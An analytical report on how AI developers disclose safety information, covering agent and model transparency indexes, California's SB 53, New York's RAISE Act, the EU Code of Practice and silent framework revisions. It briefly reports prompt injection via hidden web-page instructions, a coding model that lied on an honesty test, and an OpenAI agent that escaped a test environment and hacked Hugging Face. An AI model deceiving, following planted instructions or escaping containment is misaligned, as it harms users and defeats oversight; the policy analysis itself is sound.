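The test results for Claude Code come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of several models that its users can choose. The card covers the misuse of agents and reports results from an outside benchmark of attacks on models that use tools. Those tests are relevant, but they don't measure how often Claude Code's own permission requests prevent harm. Staufer and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this kind of documentation counts. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe only ChatGPT Agent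 and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated system card, so the figure of four is generous.

Perplexity advertises its Comet browser for tasks from "wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries" and lets it work with very little supervision. On the AI Agent Index's *Comet* page, the fields for sandboxing, internal evaluations, outside testing and capability benchmarks are all blank. Since the index lists no capability scores for Comet, it is a poor example of a developer publishing capability scores without safety scores.

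The remaining fields describe Comet's protections against prompt injection and the flaws outsiders had found in it. Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that the agent could follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, so it has evidently tested some defences, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for Comet itself.

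HubSpot tells buyers which security guidelines it refers to for its Breeze agents but not how any of the agents performed, a pattern common among agents sold to businesses. PacketLabs, a security company, carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page covers 14 agents and lists the same three sets of guidelines for each, whether the agent suggests topics for blog posts or answers customers' questions.

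Perplexity and HubSpot had both done some testing, which counts against the simplest version of the missing-tests explanation. But a penetration test may look only for ways into the software, and HubSpot may never have measured how often its agents do something harmful.

Of the 30 agents, 18 have a scheme for reporting security flaws and 25 have no published internal safety results, so at least 13 have a scheme but no published results. The developers of those agents probably know of some failures that the public doesn't. But they can't calculate a failure rate from bug reports alone, and would have to run a proper test to publish one.

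### Capabilities and risks of foundation models

Model developers publish more test results than most agent developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their main model, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, partly with an AI agent.

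Twelve of the thirteen companies published the results of capability tests when they released their models. The exception was Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of risk tests at release.

The index also scores each company on capabilities, using four of the indicators, and on risks, using five. The average scores are 40% for capabilities and 32% for risks, a much smaller gap than 12 companies against 4. The gap is smaller because the capability score also covers information that companies rarely publish. The table compares three questions that the index includes for both subjects.

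| What the company published | Companies, for capabilities | Companies, for risks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the abilities it trained for, or of the risks it considered | 7 | 9 |
| Test results at release | 12 | 4 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | 2 | 1 |

The remaining capability indicator covers how much the model's training data overlapped with the test questions, and no company earned the point. A model that has already seen the questions can do well from memory, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

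The companies' own scores vary widely, and some of the best-known ones reverse the usual pattern.

| Company | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 75% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 75% | 60% |
| Amazon, Writer | 50% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, Meta | 50% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 50% | 0% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 25% | 60% |
| Google | 25% | 20% |
| Mistral, xAI | 25% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three of the five risk points but only one of the four capability points, for publishing test results. Eight companies listed the safeguards they use, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards work. None of the three published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

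The scores depend on details of timing and wording. A company that publishes its risk results a month after release gets no credit for that indicator, which requires publication at release. Very different disclosures also count equally toward the percentages, so naming an outside testing company counts as much as publishing a full set of test results.

### How fully developers report capabilities

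Most agent developers publish no measurements of either capabilities or safety. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmarks for only 9 of the 30 agents and internal safety results for 5. These audits don't support the common summary that developers report capabilities fully and safety barely at all. Developers do describe features in detail, such as which programs an agent can connect to and what it can do there. For example, a customer can learn that an agent can update sales records, but not how often it updates the wrong one.

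At most five of the nine agents with capability benchmarks can also have internal safety results, so for between four and nine agents, the developer publishes capability scores but no safety scores of its own. Eight of the 13 model companies do the same: Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, Writer and xAI.

Some explanations, such as the fear that safety results will lead to lawsuits, depend on a difference between safety and capabilities. They apply most directly to agents with published capability scores but no safety results. The other 21 agents have neither, so fear of admitting to danger can't fully explain what is missing. Some of their developers may test products informally and have no figures to publish. Others may sell to customers who would rather see a demonstration than a benchmark.

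Readers evidently don't ignore every technical figure, which also complicates the comparison with fee notices. Wan and colleagues observe that investors, journalists and the public use published capability scores to decide which models are most useful, even though they can rarely check the scores. A benchmark score is as easy to compare as an APR, but AI companies choose which benchmarks to report, while the law fixes how lenders calculate the APR.

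A safety score could in principle attract the same attention. If developers reported how many of 100 standard attacks succeeded against each agent, journalists could rank the agents as they now rank models by ability. Safety documents may therefore attract little interest partly because of their format. The audits can't show whether buyers would act on such a ranking.

### Business customers

If developers withhold information mainly because readers are inattentive, they should publish more when their customers are professionals. The model index appears to support this prediction. Wan and colleagues class AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer as focused on business customers, and three of them hold the top three places. The four average 60% on risks and about 63% on capabilities, compared with 20% and 31% for the other nine companies.

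The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. Amazon's overall score of 39 out of 100 is slightly below the average of about 41, so the pattern comes mainly from the other three companies. All four also submitted reports about themselves, which only three of the other nine did. Companies that submitted reports scored considerably higher, so it is hard to separate the effect of having business customers from the effect of submitting a report.

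The sample may also leave out some of the more secretive companies that sell to businesses. Of the 23 companies the researchers contacted, 10 neither submitted a report nor received a score. One declined because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that serve businesses. Another said its team was too busy.

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on enterprise agents, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish more about safety than most agent developers, make 7 of the 12 chat agents but only 2 of the 13 enterprise agents.

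IBM appears in both audits, so its disclosures about a model and an agent can be compared. Its Granite 3.3 model earned every available point on risks, but its enterprise agent, watsonx Orchestrate, is not one of the four agents with their own system cards. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop the agent while it is running. Both products come from the same company and are sold mainly to businesses, so neither a general habit of secrecy nor the type of customer can explain the difference. One plausible reason is that IBM wrote a detailed report for the model index, while the agent index relied mostly on what researchers could find.

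Enterprise developers may also share results with customers in confidence, and the public record would not show it. A buyer might ask for the results of HubSpot's unpublished test, for example, but public sources don't show whether its customers have seen them or how many have asked.

Another possible reason is that developers of enterprise agents think the underlying model's system card already covers safety. Most of these agents run on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and nine of the 13 let the customer choose the model. The agent index generally gives no credit for a card that covers only the model. Claude Code did receive credit for its model's card, but a business platform running on the same model presumably wouldn't.

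A developer that sells tools for building agents also has no single agent to test, because each customer configures its own. OpenAI has published system cards for ChatGPT Agent and Codex, but the index lists none for AgentKit, its product for building agents. OpenAI faces similar legal risks and public attention for all three, so the type of product probably matters. A developer could still test a few typical setups and publish the results, as carmakers test a few versions of a model.

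Many enterprise developers may never have tested how their agents behave. Security certificates are much more common than test results. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, but no documented compliance standard for only 5. Developers may be publishing certificates because corporate purchasing departments ask for them and don't ask how agents behave. If so, these readers differ from borrowers who throw away a fee notice, because they pay attention but want other information. A clearer safety report wouldn't help much until purchasing departments also asked about agents' behaviour.

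### Marketing and lawsuits

Wan and colleagues say the likely reason companies publish less about risks than about capabilities is that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could increase a company's liability and encourage lawsuits from customers who suffer harm. They don't test this explanation.

Some of the researchers' other findings also fit the explanation that companies fear liability. All 13 companies publish terms of use and a list of prohibited uses, and the researchers point out that terms of use can help a company defend itself in court. A company that fears liability should publish general rules like these but few test results.

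Agent developers show a similar pattern. Safety frameworks are documented for 15 of the 30 agents, but internal test results for only 5. Staufer and colleagues see this as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes broad principles but only selected evidence. However, the same pattern would appear if companies wrote policies without running any tests.

Training data is a better test of whether legal risk discourages disclosure. Wan and colleagues attribute part of companies' silence about their data to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both score zero for disclosing the properties of their training data but 60% for disclosing risks. If fear of lawsuits explains their silence about data, it evidently didn't stop them from publishing safety results. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies may also keep their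 data secret from competitors.

The range of scores is also a problem for any explanation that applies equally to every company. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices explain much of the variation. Scores varied widely even among companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30.

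Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. Under full unravelling, each company would keep publishing to distinguish itself from those just below it, but the large developers seem to stop once they no longer look unusually secretive.

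The marketing half of the explanation depends on readers, because a capability score helps sales only if somebody notices it. A safety score would also help sales if buyers cared enough about it. Legal risk then matters most when the reward for publishing is small. In the earlier worked example, buyers ignored safety documents, so even a low cost of publishing was hard to recover.

A company might leave a safety report unpublished both because it fears liability and because its customers show little interest. Reducing either problem could lead the company to publish.

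### When researchers ask for information

For the 2024 edition of the model index, the organisers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public. Wan and colleagues report that companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

These companies already had the information or could easily get it, and they were willing to release it, so neither missing tests nor a strong fear of lawsuits explains why they hadn't released it earlier. They most likely hadn't seen any readers who wanted it, which supports the reader-limits explanation. But most of the new information was about the workers who prepare training data, the computing power used in training, and the rules for users. It doesn't show that companies also had unpublished risk results they would have released on request.

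Protection against model theft is closer to safety. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to their own requests. A company can describe its security measures without admitting that anyone has breached them, so this request is easier to meet than a request for a failure rate.

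Companies also responded to their draft scores, on average correcting or adding to the information on about 19 indicators and gaining almost 10 points. Low draft scores were partly due to information missing from the file, so an audit that didn't let companies respond would have made them look more secretive.

Companies don't always respond to requests for information, and one that responds once may lose interest. Fourteen companies submitted reports for the 2024 model index, but only seven did for the 2025 edition. Agent developers were even less responsive. Staufer and colleagues gave them four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied at all, and substantive comments arrived for only four of the 30 agents. A developer that expected customers to read the index would have had good reason to supply missing information. Most apparently thought it wasn't worth the effort or had nothing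 to add.

### What the counts leave out

The agent index's individual entries distinguish between information the researchers couldn't find and confirmed absence, but its overall chart combines the two. A developer that ran tests and kept the results secret therefore looks the same in the chart as one that ran none. The researchers searched mainly in English and Mandarin, so the index may understate what developers publish in other languages. However, they found that most Chinese developers had no public safety framework, even after two native speakers checked.

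A filled field can also contain very little information. The filled entries averaged 14 words, and a sentence about a protection counts the same as a detailed description. Comet's entry on the risks evaluated is filled because the researchers found that its testing targets prompt injection, though they found no results from it. An audit that scored the quality of disclosures might find a wider gap between companies than one that only counts them.

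Comparisons over time need similar care. The average score in the model index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the sample of companies changed, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others harder. Still, some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025, even though its overall position had improved greatly since 2023.

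Both indexes describe products from 2025, and developers have since released many newer ones. More recent work has also examined agents' security rather than what developers publish about them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the AI Risk Quadrant, which scored 100 agents on how attackers could reach them, how much damage a successful attack could do and what defences they had. Nearly all had weaknesses that could let an attacker take control of them with a single hostile document.

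An agent's public documentation, or lack of it, doesn't establish how easy the agent is to hijack. Comparing the security scores with the entries in the AI Agent Index would show whether buyers can treat a missing safety report as a warning. If agents with and without reports were equally easy to hijack, buyers would lose little by ignoring the reports when judging that risk.

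## Safety documents under the new disclosure laws

The latest AI Agent Index describes agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The next day, a California law, SB 53, took effect and made some safety documents compulsory for companies that train the most powerful models. The EU has a similar scheme, and New York's law will follow in January 2027. Researchers can now begin to compare how AI developers and lenders respond to mandatory disclosure.

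### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to companies that train a frontier model, which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out what these developers must write.

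The company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the company set its own thresholds and choose its own tests. After a "material modification" to the framework, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

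A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include basic information, such as the release date and intended uses, which smaller frontier developers must publish too. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card.

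Some reports go only to the government. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redaction makes publishing less risky, since a developer can report how often hostile instructions worked without revealing the successful ones. A developer could also use it as an excuse to leave out an embarrassing result.

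Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030, according to one California Assembly committee analysis, and later amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to another Assembly analysis.

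The law also has a different purpose from a fee notice. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies check what they say. Truth in Lending relied on borrowers to compare offers, but SB 53 could produce this evidence even if no customer read a safety framework.

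Model developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also provide a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The Code calls for public summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and companies can leave out sensitive commercial information.

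New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
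|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027; registration has opened | In use |
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers that sign |
| Main readers of the framework | The public and the state | The public and the state | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Code itself; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

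The AI Act's original timetable let the European Commission begin imposing those fines in August 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the state announced a team dedicated to enforcing its law. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

### How many agents the laws reach

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the clearest examples of large frontier developers in the AI Agent Index. They make 7 of its 12 chat agents and 2 of its 13 enterprise agents. They make at most four of the five browser agents, because Perplexity makes Comet, so they account for between 9 and 13 of the 30 agents. Other large technology companies in the index may also have trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold, but developers don't always publish how much computing power they used. SB 53 probably covers the makers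 of a third to a half of the agents.

Even those developers don't have to report on every agent. They must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, but they can build a new agent on a model they have already reported on without publishing another. Selling agents built on OpenAI's models doesn't give HubSpot any duties under SB 53. OpenAI has to report on a new frontier model, but it doesn't have to test what HubSpot's software lets that model do.

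The risks are also much larger than those most buyers of agents worry about. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If a browser agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and empties one customer's bank account, the harm falls far below that threshold. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it, which could rule out some failures in an agent's scaffolding.

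The law does not require most of the information missing from the AI Agent Index, so those blanks could remain even if every covered company complied. A researcher who found them still blank in 2027 would learn little about whether mandated disclosure works.

SB 53 might not force developers to run many tests either. A developer has to summarise the assessments it ran under its own framework, so if the framework promises few tests, the summary can be short. The rollover law described earlier, by contrast, required carmakers to measure a specific risk. If agent developers are silent because they have no results, a law that lets them choose their own tests may not change much.

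### What safety frameworks promise

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The most thorough assessment so far, in Zhu's view, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The assessors scored written commitments, not the quality of the companies' tests, and used criteria from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The scores therefore don't mean that the companies were doing only a fifth of what safety requires. But the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Inexperience can't explain all of this, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three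 times the median.

Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, so the low scores are a baseline for measuring the effect of the new laws. California's legislature knew that the major developers already had frameworks, but said in SB 53 that the reporting was not consistent or sufficient. It asked for a description of the company's "approach" to each of ten subjects, which a company can provide without committing to a number. The rules for the credit card table give card issuers far less discretion.

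AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the looser method, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason not to write an AI equivalent of the credit card table yet. Regulators know what a late fee is, but an official list of attacks for browser agents could be out of date within months. The drawback is that outsiders will find it hard to compare the documents.

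### Changes that developers don't announce

A framework can also change after a customer or regulator has relied on it. Zhu collected the public versions of all 12 developers' frameworks and what each developer published about its revisions. He then matched the commitments in each version with those in the next, which produced 710 entries across 12 revisions by seven developers.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it. The strict test required the account to show the direction in which the commitment or its general type had changed, while the lenient test required only a mention of either.

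Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The share of these changes that were silent, meaning not identified in the account, was 64% on the strict test and 30% on the lenient test.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent on the strict test | Silent on the lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
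| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

Google DeepMind made one change that a reader could miss. Its framework had set a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", so a reader can no longer calculate when a model would cross the threshold. The announcement still described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

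Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure excludes about 170 commitments that developers added, 57 of them by Meta in one revision. If those are included, weakened and removed commitments make up about 48% of all material changes, so the 75% figure doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict test, they left 70% of the weakened commitments unmentioned, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. If the people who write changelogs were only overlooking details, they should miss both kinds about equally often. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that describe what they have added and say less about what they have relaxed, but he doesn't infer an intention to mislead. The staff who write the account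 may be more enthusiastic about the new commitments.

Longer accounts did little to reduce omissions. Developers omitted less when they listed more individual changes, although eight revisions are too few to measure this precisely. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, and OpenAI listed 12 for 42. The most complete method is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu checked one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had omitted.

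SB 53 requires developers to justify a material modification to their framework, but not to list what changed. Zhu therefore proposes that the law also require a list of every material change and its direction. A redline would meet that requirement, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

These percentages depend heavily on judgment. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed much less about whether the developer had announced the changes, with a reliability score of about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about changes that the account mentioned only in general terms. On the simpler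 question of whether the account mentioned a change at all, the two models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the share of silent changes fell to 49% on the strict test and 20% on the lenient one.

Anyone with both versions of a document can find silent changes by comparing them. A customer who relies on the company's summary would miss many of these changes, but an auditor could find them with the kind of software Zhu used. Either would need the older text to make the comparison, however. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file at the same web address or under the same version number, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

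### A disclosure law for training data

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in such laws. It draws on Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but most of its argument concerns what developers write and whether anyone can check it.

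The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its training data includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a company used her medical history learns only whether the data includes personal information of some kind. To answer her question, the developer would have to let people search the data for a particular document, which the law doesn't require.

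The law is hard to enforce because it requires more than anyone can verify. Outsiders can't reliably reconstruct a model's training data by questioning the model, because it may have learned from a document without ever repeating it. Even if a company opens part of its data to inspection, outsiders can't easily tell what it left out. Shen and colleagues expect that checks may have to rely on complaints from people with inside knowledge, such as data workers and suppliers.

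Specific, accurate information may still change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. This problem is familiar from fee notices, but their term covers developers' behaviour as well as the public's understanding.

Safety documents for agents have the same specification gap. A summary of the model's catastrophic risks is little help to a company that wants to know how often an agent obeys instructions on hostile web pages. The enforcement gap should be smaller, because an outsider who can use an agent can attack it and compare the results with the developer's. Nobody outside the developer can repeat the collection of its training data. Regulators could therefore check some safety claims directly if they had the staff and the developer had published enough detail about its tests.

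### Disputes over particular releases

A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as high risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and the group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous".

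OpenAI maintained that the extra safeguards apply only to a model that can also work independently for long periods. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that the company also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher describes the Midas Project's own investigations, so this is one side's account. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, also concluded that the wording was clear.

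Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to follow its framework, so whether it broke the law can depend on the meaning of a single sentence. The attorney general can more easily enforce a promise to apply a particular safeguard at a particular threshold than a promise to take "appropriate measures". The law also excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which is easier to argue when the wording is vague.

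Google's dispute was about whether a product counted as new. In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, the company first said that its evaluation of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. If so, Google hadn't published them. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that this model had already been behind the updated Deep Think.

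In an earlier case, from August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but the case shows that even when a threshold is precise, people can disagree about which products it covers.

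Anthropic's response to SB 53 comes closest to the generic compliance document that critics of mandated disclosure predict. Anthropic already had a detailed framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new requirements. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the older policy's central promise to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

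Legal exposure plausibly explains why Anthropic wrote two documents, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has reason to keep its legally binding promises modest. That supports the explanation based on publishers' incentives rather than the one based on readers' inattention. But Anthropic still publishes the detailed policy, and Zhu found that the compliance document promises a changelog as well as a justification, which is more than the law requires. He also found that Anthropic had withdrawn the document's three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

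Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the pause created great pressure to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because any other finding would have required a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Still, a disclosure rule that heavily penalizes a bad result gives testers a reason not to find one.

### An incident below the reporting threshold

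In July 2026, an OpenAI agent exploited a software flaw to break out of a test environment, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a letter to OpenAI, several state attorneys general said the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Assembly's analysis records that late amendments limited some categories of incident to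 those that cause actual harm.

Europe's rules were broader, at least in this case. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Although the two laws have similar aims, their reporting requirements differed for this hack because they define an incident differently.

The hack led to the most visible official action so far. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later served the company with a subpoena. That is a serious step, but it followed a security failure that other people had noticed, so it doesn't show that the state is checking whether routine safety documents are complete or true.

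In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Unravelling theory suggests another motive, which is that a company that already has safety staff and test results gains if its rivals have to publish their own results.

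### Outside audits and unfavourable disclosures

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would add independent, state-licensed audits, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Such audits could help with the problem that Shen and colleagues describe, because an auditor with access to a company's records can see tests the company never published.

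How much audits help would depend on what the auditors check. Gallagher warns that an audit against a weak standard proves little, and expects Anthropic would easily pass one based on its own compliance framework. At the national level, companies have begun to adopt a safety framework that President Trump laid out, but Duball describes it as self-regulatory.

Developers sometimes disclose damaging information. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. Duball reports that the company also revealed more rogue activity by its agents while it was under investigation in California.

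OpenAI's admissions suggest that fear of bad publicity doesn't always keep developers quiet. The company may have judged that candour would earn it credit with researchers and regulators, who are more likely than ordinary customers to read such reports. It may also have expected investigators to find out anyway. The admissions can't show how much else the company has kept to itself.

### How closely the pattern resembles fee notices

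Formal compliance looks similar to what happened in consumer finance. The largest developers publish frameworks and system cards, and the disputes are mostly about whether they did what the documents promised. A company can follow the wording of a rule and still defeat some of its purpose, as British banks did when they put the box on the back of a letter.

There is also good evidence that the documents are vague, but less evidence that the law made them so. The frameworks already scored poorly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's compliance document is the best example of a company writing something thinner for legal purposes, but it is only one case. If safety frameworks turn out to be generic, the closest precedent is the single consent statement that a Michigan hospital unit used for all its procedures, rather than the credit card table.

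It is too early to call the laws' effect weak, because nobody has measured whether SB 53 made agents safer, led developers to run more tests or changed what customers buy. Weak enforcement is a reason to expect little effect, since Truth in Lending protected borrowers better where regulators enforced it. But a violation may cost a company that sells to banks and governments far more than a $1 million fine, because it could lose larger contracts if a court found that it had misled the public about safety.

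### What a before-and-after comparison would need

Zhu makes a rough comparison by splitting the revisions at January 1, 2026. On the strict test, 60% of material changes were silent before that date and 67% after it. But the mix of companies differed, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. For the two companies together, the rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%. These figures provide no evidence that the duty to justify changes made revisions easier to follow, but two companies are far too few for a firm conclusion.

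The AI Agent Index is a better starting point, because its snapshot dates from the day before SB 53 took effect. Researchers could fill in the same 45 fields for the same agents again and compare the changes for covered developers' agents with the changes for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues applied this difference-in-differences method to credit cards, but the groups they compared were much more alike. The covered AI developers were already publishing more about safety than the others, and the gap might have kept growing without any law.

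The sample is also small. Suppose that 11 of the agents come from covered developers and 4 of those had their own system cards at the start. An increase to 7 a year later could easily be due to chance. Researchers would do better to follow every release by these companies over several years and record what each document contains, as well as whether it exists. Useful details include the number of attempts in each test, the failure rate, and whether the test used the agent or only the underlying model.

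Test dates matter most for explaining why a company didn't publish results earlier, because they show whether it had any at the time. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give these dates, so researchers may have to get them from auditors, investigators or former employees.

Other events will make the law's effect hard to isolate. The Hugging Face hack, the investigations that followed, Trump's self-regulatory framework and the start of fines under the EU's AI Act all fell within a few months and affect mostly the same companies. New York's law will add to these in January. Comparing states won't help, since a document on a company's website is available everywhere. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold would be fairer, but there may be only a handful of them.

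To find out whether disclosure made agents safer, researchers would need a measure independent of developers. They could test each agent on the same hostile web pages before and after its developer had to report, adding new attacks over time so that companies couldn't prepare for a fixed list. The law would have failed to improve safety if the documents got better but the agents were just as easy to hijack. If the agents became harder to hijack even though customers ignored the reports, the law would have influenced developers directly, as contaminant reports did with American water utilities.

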